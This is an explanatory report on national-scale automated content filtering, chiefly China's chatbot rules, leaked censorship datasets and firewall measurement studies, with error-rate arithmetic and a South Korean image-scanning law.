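# Automated Content Filtering at National Scale and What It Reveals About AI as an Information Gatekeeper

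## How automated filtering works and how its errors are counted

Automated content filtering uses software to decide whether a post, message, web page or chatbot answer stays available, without a person judging each case. Some governments run the filters themselves, as China does on the links between its internet and the rest of the world. More often, a state sets the rules and penalties, and private companies have to build and run the filters. This is called delegated enforcement. Large platforms also filter under their own rules.

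The usual reason to automate filtering is the volume of content. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, and within 24 hours Facebook users had tried to upload versions of the video at least 1.5 million times. Facebook's systems blocked about 1.2 million of these at upload, according to Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020) in *Algorithmic content moderation*. The software's share of the work has since grown, and by June 2026 AI did half of the content review at Meta, Facebook's parent company, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives a target of more than 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

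### Network, platform and chatbot

A network filter works on traffic in transit. Zhang and Sastry (2025), in *Censorship Chokepoints*, survey the usual methods. The network can return a false address when a user's device looks up a website's name (DNS poisoning), or it can inspect passing traffic and break the connection. Spanish internet providers used such methods against websites during the 2017 Catalan referendum, and Indian providers have used them to block several thousand sites on government or court orders. When traffic is encrypted, the network can usually identify the site a user wants but not the specific content, so it must block the whole site or nothing. The typical error is overblocking, where a broad rule also blocks sites that nobody meant to target.

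Much of what people in China write never reaches the national firewall, because it travels between users of domestic apps. *Service-Level Censorship*, Batke and Edelson's investigation for the online magazine ChinaFile, describes the filtering inside those apps. Companies delete posts, drop messages from group chats, and return either no search results or only results from approved sources. Some of this filtering is invisible to the people it affects. By 2012, the microblogging platform Weibo had begun to hide certain posts from everyone except their authors. Authors who do not know that a post is hidden will not complain, so a count of mistakes based on complaints would miss these cases.

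Some filters work in more than one of these locations. The Chinese video app YY checks chat messages on the user's phone against stored keyword lists. When a message matches, the app sends the text and the identities of the sender and receiver to the company's server.

Chatbots, which companies in China must register with the internet regulator, can be filtered at two points. Developers can limit what a model learns, or train it to give approved answers, so that the model itself declines a question, which is called a refusal. A separate filter can also check the conversation as it happens. Stopping the exchange at the user's question is called input blocking, and stopping the answer is called output blocking. Users of the Chinese model DeepSeek have seen an answer appear and then be replaced seconds later by a suggestion to talk about something else. The separate filter is part of the service,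 not the model, so it can be absent when the model runs elsewhere. Batke and Edelson note that the same Chinese chatbot gives less censored answers on a foreign server without that filter, although some models are censored through training and stay censored wherever they run.

### From word lists to written policies

The oldest technique is the keyword list. Software checks each post against a list of forbidden terms and removes any post that contains one or passes it to a reviewer. Simple lists ignore context and catch innocent words that contain a forbidden string. Operators refine them by matching combinations of terms. A Chinese content reviewer told an interviewer that the term "concentration camp" is not sensitive alone, only together with "Xinjiang", the region where human-rights abuses are a censored subject. Users respond by changing the spelling. As late as 2015, Chinese posts that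 replaced sensitive words with homophones stayed up three times longer than similar posts without them. Companies later began checking for homophones too.

Matching looks for images, video and audio that somebody has already identified. The software reduces each known file to a short fingerprint, or hash, and compares the fingerprint of every new upload with the list. Cryptographic hashes match only identical files, so changing a single pixel prevents a match. Perceptual hashes record features such as shapes or sound frequencies, so similar files get similar fingerprints. This catches cropped or watermarked copies, but an operator has to choose how similar two fingerprints must be to count as a match. Perceptual hashing is also open to sabotage, since somebody can craft a forbidden-looking image with the same fingerprint as a harmless one, such as a company logo, and get the harmless one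 blocked.

Neither method helps with a new sentence or photograph, so companies train classifiers. People label thousands of examples as breaking or not breaking a rule, and a statistical model learns which features go with which label. The model then scores each new item for how likely it is to break the rule. The operator sets a threshold, and items that score above it are removed, made less visible, or queued for a reviewer. The features that predict a label may not be the ones a person would name. Gorwa and colleagues cite early tests of Perspective, a Google tool for scoring "toxic" comments, in which the single word "Arabs" scored 63% and "I love führer" scored 3%.

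Moving a classifier's threshold to reduce missed material increases false alarms, and moving it the other way does the reverse. *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* (Wilde, 2026) reports that when German researchers tuned classifiers to miss as little as possible in seized child-abuse evidence, the classifiers wrongly flagged five to seven per cent of innocent images, including images of flowers.

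A traditional classifier learns from examples that people labelled under a rule, but never processes the rule itself. With large language models, the technology behind chatbots, an operator can now supply the written policy together with the post. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines the task as joining an instruction, a policy P and a piece of content C into one prompt, then having the model estimate the probability that C violates P. Its sample prompt also contains the account's name, stated country, follower count and recent posts, so the verdict on a sentence can depend on who wrote it.

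Editing the policy text now changes the filter's behaviour without retraining, which *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) presents as the main attraction of the approach. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of an open model of this kind, concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that running a reasoning model over everything on a platform is slow and expensive. In some areas OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content and runs the reasoning model only on that. Neumann and Turk (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a policy in a prompt influences what a model does but cannot govern it absolutely, a problem that better models would not remove. The filter may apply a different rule from the written one, and only testing will show how much they differ.

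### What is left for human reviewers

People write the rules, label the training data and set the thresholds. They also judge some individual cases, though seldom all. Facebook said in 2018 that its system for terrorist content sent most suspect posts to specialist reviewers in order of score, and removed a post automatically only when its score was very high.

In its *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026), Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, distinguishes between deciding what happens to a particular image and checking samples of the software's decisions to find out how well it performs. The term "human review" often covers both. Ofcom asks for more review where a company has tuned its filter to catch as much as possible, since a larger share of what it flags will then be innocent.

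The time available limits how much judgement a reviewer can add. A worker at a major Chinese search engine told an interviewer in 2024 that frontline reviewers inspect more than 10,000 items a day. Over an eight-hour shift, that is under three seconds per item.

### Wrongful removals, misses and the base rate

A wrongful removal, or false positive, is the removal of content that the rule allows. A miss, or false negative, is forbidden content that stays up. Misses are measured by recall, the share of rule-breaking items that the filter caught. Wrongful removals are measured by precision, the share of removed items that did break the rule. Facebook's recall at upload for the Christchurch attack video was about 80%, counting only the copies the company knew of.

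A filter's precision depends heavily on how rare forbidden content is. In a hypothetical example, a platform carries 100 million posts a day, and 0.1% of them, or 100,000, break a rule. A filter with 95% recall catches 95,000 of these and misses 5,000. If it also removes 1% of the 99.9 million innocent posts, it wrongly removes 999,000. Only 95,000 of the 1,094,000 removals are then correct, a precision of about 9%.

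In general, if b is the share of posts that break the rule, r the recall and f the share of innocent posts removed, then

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

The table keeps the invented platform and its 95% recall and changes only f.

| Innocent posts removed | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95,000 | 999,000 | about 9% |
| 0.1% | 95,000 | 99,900 | about 49% |
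| 0.01% | 95,000 | 9,990 | about 90% |

Even a filter that leaves 999 of every 1,000 innocent posts alone is wrong in about half of its removals. The filter in the top row makes the right decision on 99% of all posts, but a filter that removed nothing would be right on 99.9%, because only one post in 1,000 should be removed, so accuracy in this sense is close to useless as a measure of a mass filter.

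The same arithmetic shows why companies stack filters. If a second filter with the rates in the top row rechecked only the 1,094,000 flagged posts, and its errors were independent of the first filter's, it would confirm 90,250 correct removals and 9,990 wrongful ones. Precision would rise to 90%, and recall would fall to about 90%. In practice, two models are likely to misclassify some of the same slang or satire, so the gain will be smaller. Human reviewers could recheck the posts instead, but at a minute per post this would take about 2,300 reviewers every day.

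Published error figures are often hard to match to one of these measures. According to a leaked Meta document cited by EFF, an American digital-rights group, the company's terrorism filters wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This almost certainly means that 77% of the deleted posts were nonviolent, a precision of 23%. If the filters had deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts, little Arabic conversation would have survived on Facebook. On the invented platform above, a filter that removed only about 0.3% of innocent posts would have a precision that low.

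Meta says its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Drawing on the Guardian's reporting, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees say the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should not. Both accounts may be right, since an average can improve while results in one language get worse. The 13% figure cannot be converted into precision without the human error rate, and the reduction is small compared with the tenfold steps in the table.

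Recall is harder to establish than precision. A company can estimate precision by checking a sample of removals, but to estimate recall it must find the violations among everything that stayed up. Ofcom therefore wants companies to examine undetected content as well, through user reports and sampling. For known images, a tester can feed copies to the software and count how many it finds. Wilde argues that no one can establish the error rate in advance for abuse images nobody has yet identified, because there is no comparable test set. That is a strong claim, since a company could have experts label a random sample of traffic, which would work tolerably well where violations are common. But the sample would have to be enormous where violations are very rare, and it would soon be out of date where criminals change their methods to avoid detection.

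### An accurate filter and a just one

None of these measures evaluates the rule itself. In mid-2023 official cremation statistics began to disappear from Chinese government websites and social media. The statistics had shown a huge jump in cremations after the government abruptly ended its zero-COVID policy, and that jump contradicted the official account of the death toll. Under a rule banning those statistics, a filter that deleted every copy of them and nothing else would have perfect precision and recall.

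The point also applies outside authoritarian states. Facebook once wrote its hate-speech rules to treat all racial categories alike, which left sub-categories such as "black children" unprotected. A better classifier would have left them unprotected more consistently. Gorwa and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly accurate system has unequal effects, because someone has to choose which idea of offence it enforces, and that smooth automation may hide that choice from the public.

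Batke and Edelson call a removal censorship when a government asks for it, formally or informally, and the company faces real consequences for refusing. They treat other removals as content moderation under private rules. The difference matters a great deal to the person affected, who can leave a platform more easily than a country. Some arrangements fall in between. In 2016 four American companies agreed with the European Commission to remove hateful speech within 24 hours under their own terms of service. Whether that counts as censorship depends on how seriously one takes the possibility that refusing would have led to legislation.

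Sometimes the rule is uncertain. Chinese authorities do not give companies complete lists of forbidden terms, and the lists that companies compile differ from one another and change over time. A deletion can be correct according to the company's list but wrong according to the officials it was meant to satisfy, so anyone counting errors has to state which rule they are using.

The evidence on these systems bears on four questions. How often do filters misapply their rules? Whose values do those rules reflect, and how do they change? Who can be held accountable for a removal that no person decided on? Does automation make political control of information easier, or create new difficulties for the governments that rely on it?

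## What laws, leaked files and insiders show about who runs the filters

China is the best-documented case, because its government has published much of what it demands of chatbot companies. The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued jointly with six other ministries and agencies. They took effect on 15 August 2023. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe them as an extension of China's existing censorship of social media. Companies monitor and remove content, and the CAC monitors the companies and can fine them or shut them down.

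### From the 2023 rules to a working filter

The Measures cover any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to universities or companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, which includes patriotism and harmony. It also bans content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, as well as terrorism, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". Moderators anywhere would recognise some of these categories, but harm to the nation's image has no obvious boundary, so companies have to guess where the regulator would put it. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, companies must in practice keep data that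 the party considers politically sensitive out of their training sets.

Article 9 gives providers the legal responsibility of a producer of online content, so a chatbot company answers for its model's output much as a publisher would. If the company discovers illegal output, Article 14 obliges it to stop the output, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. It must also warn, restrict or cut off people who use the service for illegal activities, keep the records and report those users. Social media companies were already reporting users. Batke and Edelson cite a 2021 study by Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller, which found that platforms chose whom to report mainly by users' influence and how widely others shared their posts, and less by topic.

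Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. Pan and Xu read this as a requirement for government approval of every Chinese model before release. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners, describe two filings, one with the central CAC for the algorithm and one with its provincial office for the generative service. The Diplomat (2025) describes a published safety assessment with test questions on the country's political direction, core values, territorial sovereignty, important historical issues and religion. It also reports that a model can apparently pass with about 10% unsafe answers, which is fairly lenient for a regime that can close a company over a single article.

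Companies completed 64 filings in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 446 more in 2025, for a total of 748. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the total had reached 796 by 28 February 2026, and another 481 applications that run on another company's filed model had completed a simpler local registration. The Carnegie Endowment sees the acceleration as a sign that the authorities have grown confident they can control what models produce, but it may only mean that more companies applied. The counts cover only completed filings, so they cannot show how many applicants the CAC turned away or how much a model had to change before it passed.

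Companies had some influence over the rules. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all training data and outputs, a standard that no language model could meet. Chinese scholars published objections, and Baidu, the search company, lobbied quietly. The final text requires providers only to take "effective measures" to increase these qualities in their training data.

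Batke and Edelson argue that the state benefits from not giving companies a complete blocklist. A company could use an official list to excuse leaving up forbidden content that the list omitted. Without a list, a cautious company removes whatever seems close to being forbidden. Officials do send detailed orders about particular cases. In August 2023 they told platforms to delete a band's songs, videos, hashtags, encyclopaedia entries and merchandise, but to leave up content that criticised the band. A keyword filter cannot carry out that order, because the band's name appears in both kinds of post.

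Miller studied censored posts and internal chat logs from Weibo and found that platforms disobeyed some state directives when obeying would have driven users away. Outside testing cannot show this, because a post left up by choice looks the same as one the filter missed. The authorities evidently suspect that platforms disobey. According to 2020 government purchasing records cited by Batke and Edelson, the CAC paid a state research body, the Institute of Information Engineering, for software that would post forbidden material on commercial platforms and immediately check how they reacted.

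### Audits and the "Clear and Bright" campaigns

Chatbots get similar inspections. Article 19 of the Measures requires providers to explain their training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors on request. Carnegie Endowment reports that specialised CAC teams audited models, focusing strongly on whether they gave high rates of "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions. A model that recites the official position on Taiwan would presumably pass, since an appropriate response need not be a refusal. Carnegie Endowment also suggests that regulators might tolerate some failures because a chatbot's mistake reaches one user, whereas a social media post can reach millions.

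The CAC also runs campaigns, such as the three-month "Clear and Bright: Rectifying the Abuse of AI Technology", which began on 30 April 2025. The launch notice, which China IP Law Update's *China Launches Special Campaign* (2025) quotes in English, included a plan to make platforms improve their detection of AI-generated content. According to the regulator's later account of what companies had done, part of which Pan and Xu translate, the chatbot developer BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and set strict standards for collecting data from the web. The software company 360 and DeepInsight Technology improved the models they use to recognise meaning so that they could block "politically sensitive and pornographic content" more accurately. Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results* adds that the social media app Xiaohongshu fine-tuned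 its models and that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, ran simulated attacks on its own systems.

This passage is the most direct evidence that state pressure changes the filters themselves, since the regulator takes credit for the change, but it is weak evidence of how much they changed. The CAC had an incentive to present the campaign as a success, and the passage gives no error rates from before or after. "Accuracy" may mean only that the filters caught more.

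Much of the campaign had little to do with politics. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media, found that companies were mostly removing "one-click undress" apps, unlabelled AI videos and similar material. It also found that Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, seems to have removed videos explaining how to reach ChatGPT, which China blocks. The published totals include all of these removals, so they are not a count of political censorship.

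A second campaign against AI abuses began on 30 April 2026. According to an official notice on gov.cn, the Chinese government's website, its aims include checking models' registration, safety review and training data, and acting against low-grade AI content, or "digital swill". MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) reports that companies including Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and DeepSeek strengthened their safeguards, and that the authorities removed nine open-source datasets. The OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives later figures.

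| Results announced or reported | AI products or apps | Posts | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | over 3,500 | over 960,000 | 3,700 |
| July 2026 | over 14,000 | over 6 million | over 26,000 |
| September 2026 | 2,400 | over 5.6 million | 49,000 |

The two 2026 rows cannot be running totals, because the later one has fewer posts, though it has more accounts. They probably cover different phases of the campaign or count different things. The steep rise from 2025 to 2026 may reflect more AI content, a broader campaign or a looser definition of a violation.

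### A dataset on an open server

Leaks can show what somebody built, not just what the state asks for in official texts. In March 2025 the China Media Project (2025) reported on hundreds of gigabytes of data that Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, had found on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. The data consisted of articles, each attached to the same instruction for a language model to act as "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and analyse the article in full. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* puts the dataset at 300 gigabytes and 133,000 pieces of content. The prompts told the model to sort and rank the material using 38 categories, ranging from sport and culture to politically sensitive topics.

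A language model thus did the labelling that people usually do for a classifier, which would make a filter much cheaper to train or update. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that a model trained on such instructions would make state information control considerably more efficient and finely graded than keyword filters and manual review do.

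His judgement is about what such a system could do, and the files do not show that anybody used it. Hofer found the data and the China Media Project examined it, but nobody has established where it came from. The link to Baidu does not settle this, since a company can host data that belongs to somebody else. "Public sentiment management" is also the name of a Chinese industry that monitors online opinion for clients, and a monitoring firm may sort articles without removing any of them. The China Media Project reads the data as showing how the government is "likely" directing technology companies, which goes somewhat further than the dataset can support. The dataset contains no record of removals, so nobody can calculate precision or recall from it.

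### The Geedge files

The second leak came from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells network filtering equipment to governments, and MESA Lab, a research group it works with closely. MESA Lab is at the same Institute of Information Engineering that the CAC hired to test platforms. On 11 September 2025 somebody published roughly 600 gigabytes of their documents, source code and messages. Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, lists Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan as buyers of Geedge's main product, a gateway that inspects traffic as it passes through a country's network. According to TechNadu's *Geedge Networks Linked to China’s Great Firewall Export*, the company's products can also monitor individual mobile subscribers in real time.

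According to Anonymous Network Community's *The Internet Coup* (2025), a summary of InterSecLab's report on the files, the digital security laboratory learned of them in about December 2024 and spent about ten months checking and analysing them with partner organisations before publishing. GFW Report's *Geedge & MESA Leak* lists Amnesty International, Justice for Myanmar and three newsrooms among the other teams that worked on the documents. The files have been verified much more thoroughly than the Baidu-linked dataset.

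*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Nathan Law, 2026) summarises what InterSecLab found in the files about the role of AI. Software scores behaviour, looks for unusual patterns in network traffic and flags some users or connections as suspicious. Analysts review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do next. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, sees the continued need for analysts as grounds for some optimism among dissidents. Analysts also have a good deal of power, because by adjusting the sensitivity they can bring more innocent people under suspicion without changing any written rule. Law gives no figure for how many alerts are wrong.

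Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that Geedge began installing its system in Myanmar in 2023, two years after the military coup, and helped the junta block 55 apps. These included the messaging apps Signal and WhatsApp and several tools for evading censorship. Blocking a named app requires no AI, and most of what the junta bought was probably conventional traffic inspection with some machine scoring added.

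*Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) is the first analysis of code from a core component of a national censorship system. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) extracted 6,915,266 website domains from the leaked files and tested them from five locations. Of the domains they found censored, 298,955 (93.7%) appeared on neither of the two lists that censorship researchers use most, so a study that tested only those lists would have missed them. The finding does not prove that Geedge's equipment did the blocking, and a domain may appear in a company's files for reasons other than censorship.

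Leaked company files record what a vendor built, sold or promised, but each government then configures its own system, and the settings in use today may differ from those in the 2025 files.

### The people who do the censoring

Insiders agree that people still do much of the censorship work. The fullest evidence is the Open Technology Fund's *A Silent, Silencing Industry*, a January 2025 study whose author stayed anonymous for safety. The author trained a classifier, with repeated manual checks, to find online job advertisements in China from 2015 to 2022 that included censorship duties. It identified more than 1.73 million, but only about 560,000 of them with high confidence.

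Most employers treated the work as low-skilled. Employers asked for Communist Party membership in about 1% of the advertisements and for a foreign language or a dialect in about 2%. Some advertisements used job titles such as "content safety" or "customer service". Full-time censorship jobs paid on average over 1,000 yuan less than the similar jobs that a large recruitment site recommended beside each advertisement, while part-time ones paid about the same. The comparison depends on how the site identifies similar jobs, which it does from users' browsing behaviour, but the lower full-time pay fits the rest of the evidence.

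Censorship jobs clustered in Beijing and Guangdong early in the period, but employers later placed a growing share in inland provinces such as Sichuan, Hubei and Anhui, where salaries are lower and graduates are plentiful. More than 3,000 recruitment companies supplied censors to other firms. ByteDance, which owns Douyin, used one of them before handing the work to its own subsidiary. People's Daily Online, a state-owned news company, also sells training and other censorship services to private firms, which must follow rules that the state declines to spell out.

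This hiring happened while companies were automating. Before 2018, censorship was mostly a part-time duty for editors and website managers, but by that year most of the advertised jobs were full-time. The Open Technology Fund attributes the change to the rise of short video and livestreaming, the hardest material for software to judge. Automation also creates work for people. Huya, a livestreaming company, told American securities regulators that its software screens streams first and then passes what it finds to a manual team. As uploads grow, a filter with low precision flags more innocent items for reviewers to clear.

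Fear of punishment gives companies a reason to keep paying human censors. In 2017 the bicycle-sharing company Bluegogo used tank icons in a Beijing promotion in early June, near the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, and the Open Technology Fund attributes the company's bankruptcy to this. Yet job advertisements show no clear increase in the hiring of censors after the CAC penalised companies, and no measurable change after technical breakthroughs, patents or updates to censorship software. The data end in 2022, before companies could use current language models as moderators, so they cannot settle whether automation will eventually replace these workers. They also count advertisements rather than hires, and one advertisement may have filled twenty posts or none.

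The search-engine worker whose 2024 interview Batke and Edelson quote also said that AI has "already" blocked a lot of content before any person sees it, and that reviewers cannot look at what it removed. He was confident that people would still be needed for subtle cases. But if his account holds generally, people in this system mostly check what the software let through or could not classify with confidence, and content it wrongly blocked stays blocked unless somebody complains.

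### South Korea's duty to scan images

Democracies also delegate filtering to private companies. South Korea amended its Telecommunications Business Act after a scandal over sexual exploitation in online chat rooms, and since 2021 the law has required services such as the messaging app KakaoTalk to screen uploads. In 2026 the government moved to extend this duty to internet communities and forums, according to *South Korean Online Communities Will Need to Scan Every Images* (2026), a discussion thread on the privacy forum Privacy Guides. Site owners would have to use AI to scan every uploaded image and video, starting on 1 July 2026.

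The thread is a much weaker source than a statute. Its main contributor opposes the policy and says they have no legal expertise. The thread doesn't list any exemptions, so it remains unclear whether small sites must comply. It links to two Korean sources. The first, a May 2026 article in the games publication Gameple, describes the plan as AI pre-screening of images and reports that the public is divided over the need for protection and the threat to free expression. The second is a post about a government briefing by the owner of Ruliweb, a large forum. The owner wrote that officials had spoken of a six-month grace period but then insisted on July. According to the post, when site owners objected that they couldn't get the equipment in time, officials replied that equipment was not their concern.

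The cost of filtering could matter as much as the rule. The contributor says owners must buy data-centre graphics processors themselves, which a large platform could afford more easily than a hobby forum. The Chinese rules have a similar effect. The Open Technology Fund calls censorship capacity an "entry bar" for companies that host a lot of user content.

As the contributor understands it, the Korean law concerns sexual images taken or shared without consent and child abuse material, a far narrower target than "core socialist values". The contributor also says that filters under the 2021 law have blocked swimsuit photographs, anime drawings and linear algebra problems. These are anecdotes, with no count of the images the filters handled correctly. An image classifier could plausibly make such errors, and the removals would be wrongful under the law as the contributor describes it.

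### Who can contest a decision

Article 15 of China's Interim Measures requires chatbot providers to set up an easy way to complain, publish their time limits and report the outcome. Article 18 lets users report to the authorities a service that breaks the rules. But the Measures don't require providers to tell users when a filter has blocked something, and they provide no way to take a complaint to a court or an independent body. A company that restores the wrong thing after a complaint faces penalties under Article 21. On social media, a block can also be invisible to the person it affects. WeChat, for example, stopped notifying senders of blocked messages in 2016.

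Companies have slightly more room to resist the rules than their users do. Baidu could lobby against a draft of the rules, and Weibo could quietly leave a post up. Once the rules are in force, however, a company protects itself mainly by satisfying its inspectors, who must keep confidential any secrets they learn during an audit. Users therefore cannot easily find out what standard a chatbot had to meet.

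People on a network that runs Geedge's equipment have no obvious way to find out that the software has scored their traffic as suspicious, let alone to challenge the analyst's decision. In Myanmar, a person who lost access to Signal would have to complain to the junta that wanted it blocked.

In South Korea, a forum owner can publish a scathing account of a government briefing, journalists can report the dispute, and the Constitutional Court can strike down a statute. These are ways to fight the rule. A user whose holiday photograph disappears only needs a person to look at it again, but nothing in the forum thread indicates that the scanning duty provides one.

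## Testing China's firewall and social media filters from outside

Neither the Chinese state nor the companies that filter on its behalf publish a full list of what they block, so researchers test the filters themselves. Some send material through a live system and record what gets through. Others copy posts as soon as they appear and check later which have disappeared. Both methods record decisions about real content without relying on an insider's honesty or a regulator's account of its own campaign.

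### Blocking by domain name

The national firewall is the easiest filter to test because researchers abroad can trigger its DNS poisoning. When a device looks up a forbidden name, the firewall sends a false address, which usually arrives before the genuine one because the firewall is closer to the user. The device accepts whichever comes first. The firewall responds in the same way to look-up requests entering China.

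Hoang, Niaki and colleagues (2021), in *How Great is the Great Firewall?*, built a system to monitor which domain names the firewall blocks. A computer at an American university sent requests for domain names to two machines in China that the researchers controlled. Those machines could not answer, so any answer had to come from the firewall. The researchers then rechecked the blocked names from inside China. They tested every name at least three times a day, because data can get lost and the firewall sometimes fails under heavy load. Between April and December 2020 they tested 534 million domain names and found that the firewall blocked about 311,000 of them.

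Researchers worked out the firewall's rules by adding random characters before and after each blocked domain name and testing the result. The rule against torproject.org, the website of the anonymity software Tor, covered every name that ended in those letters, so the firewall also blocked mentorproject.org. About 41,000 of the 311,000 blocked names (13%) were unrelated sites caught this way. Rules against three short names (919.com, jetos.com and 33a.com) caused 15,000 of these mistakes.

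The firewall's precision was about 87%, on a generous definition that counts a block as correct whenever the site belongs to the name in the rule, whatever the site contains. An unrelated name had about a one in 13,000 chance of being blocked, but mistakes still made up more than a tenth of all blocks because the firewall had so few real targets among hundreds of millions of names. For 77,000 censored names, false addresses from the firewall had also leaked into public look-up services that people outside China use, such as those of Google and Cloudflare.

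*GFWeb* (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024) tested over a billion domain names between February 2022 and September 2023 and extended the earlier study to the filters that inspect web traffic. By then the operators had corrected nine of the ten rules that had caused the most overblocking, by adding a missing dot in front of the name. They may have learned of the mistake from the earlier study or found it themselves. The firewall became more accurate but no more permissive. Over the period, its filter for unencrypted web traffic blocked 943,000 registered domains on its own.

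Repeated tests can also show when censors change what they block. In 2023, around the time the CAC published its draft rules for generative AI, the firewall began blocking chat.openai.com, the model-sharing site huggingface.co, and a growing number of domains with "GPT" in their names.

### A second firewall in Henan

In August 2023, people in Henan, China's third most populous province, began reporting that they could not open sites that worked elsewhere in the country. For *A Wall Behind A Wall*, Wu, Zohaib and colleagues rented servers there and confirmed that equipment separate from the national firewall was inspecting traffic leaving the province, including traffic to other parts of China. They found nothing similar in the six other provinces and cities they tested, though they could test only from commercial data centres, and in Henan they tested only one internet provider. They compared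 the two firewalls from November 2023 to March 2025, with a seven-month gap in 2024.

| | National firewall | Henan firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Domains ever blocked, of 227 million tested weekly | 741,542 | 4,196,532 |
| Popular sites ever blocked, of the top million | 25,441 | 175,925 |
| Median time a site stayed blocked | 256 days (the whole test) | 21 days |

Henan's totals are so high partly because of short-lived blanket rules. In early 2024 the provincial firewall blocked every tested site ending in .com.au (5,334 sites), .co.za (2,075) and .org.uk (1,547), for periods ranging from a day to almost four weeks. It also blocked the official websites of Texas, Alabama and other American states, which the national firewall did not block.

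Wu and colleagues think some of the blanket rules may have been mistakes. Business and computing sites made up about 41% of the popular sites on the provincial blocklist in one sample, against 24% for the national firewall, and they suggest a link to the mass protests over a banking scandal in Henan in 2022. This link is rather speculative, because the sample covers a period when the .com.au rule was switched on and off. A rule that blocks thousands of Australian companies would raise the share of business sites even if the banking scandal played no part.

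The provincial firewall probably also missed many of the connections it targeted, because of a technical limitation. Wu and colleagues estimate that it could stop only about 20% of them, based on an hour of traffic at an American university. The share may differ for Chinese traffic.

These figures count websites, not visits, so they do not show what share of ordinary traffic a rule stops. In a July 2024 test, the national firewall blocked 479 of the world's 10,000 most popular sites, almost 5%. But most names on the 2020 blocklist were obscure, and only 1.3% of the underlying rules targeted one of the 100,000 most popular sites. The mistaken blocks of 2020 therefore probably interrupted very little everyday browsing, while a rule against every company site in Australia would have interrupted more.

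### Deleted posts and planted posts

To study censorship on Chinese social media, researchers have to find out which posts disappear. In 2013 the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts published a study of more than 11 million posts from almost 1,400 Chinese websites. Their software downloaded posts before censors could act and then revisited each one from computers around the world to check whether it was still there.

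The researchers looked for bursts of posts on a single topic, identified the event behind each burst, and classified the event by its collective-action potential, meaning whether it might bring people together in person. Coders agreed on events much more reliably than on individual posts. When an event had this potential, censors removed posts about it whether they supported or attacked the government. Criticism of the state on other topics mostly stayed up, even when it was vitriolic. In a talk on this work, King (2015) said that about 200,000 people in government and companies did the censoring, usually within a few hours.

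The 2013 study could not detect posts that never appeared. Many sites held some submissions for inspection before publication, and if most of those were criticisms, the apparent tolerance of criticism would have been an illusion. King, Pan and Roberts (2014) therefore ran an experiment, described in *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, in which they opened accounts on numerous sites across the country, wrote many original posts and randomly assigned different types of post to accounts. Ordinary posts about protests may differ from other posts in their authors or wording, and either difference might explain a deletion. Random assignment removes that problem, at least for differences between accounts.

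A planted post could stay up, disappear within about a day, wait in a queue and then be published or deleted, or lead to the closure of the account. Two-thirds of the sites automatically held at least some posts for a person to review. The results matched the collective-action pattern. Censors tended to delete posts about protests and rallies, including rallies in favour of a popular policy, and to leave criticism of top leaders alone. They also left up posts about protests abroad, posts about campaigns that took place only online, and posts about Tibet and Xinjiang that did not concern a collective-action event.

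King and colleagues also set up a social media site in China, open only to their team. They rented a server, installed widely used forum software and asked the supplier's support staff how other customers satisfied the government. The staff were paid to answer such questions, which avoided the usual difficulties of interviewing censors. By default the software reviewed nothing. Site owners could choose to hold posts by keyword, forum, internet address or type of user, and their choices varied widely.

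King told The World (2014) that the automated keyword process was "wholly ineffective" because users had learned to disguise sensitive words. Sites achieved the government's aims only because large numbers of people corrected the software, releasing held posts and deleting others it had let through. In 2014 the censors made the decisions, and the software only chose some of what they read first.

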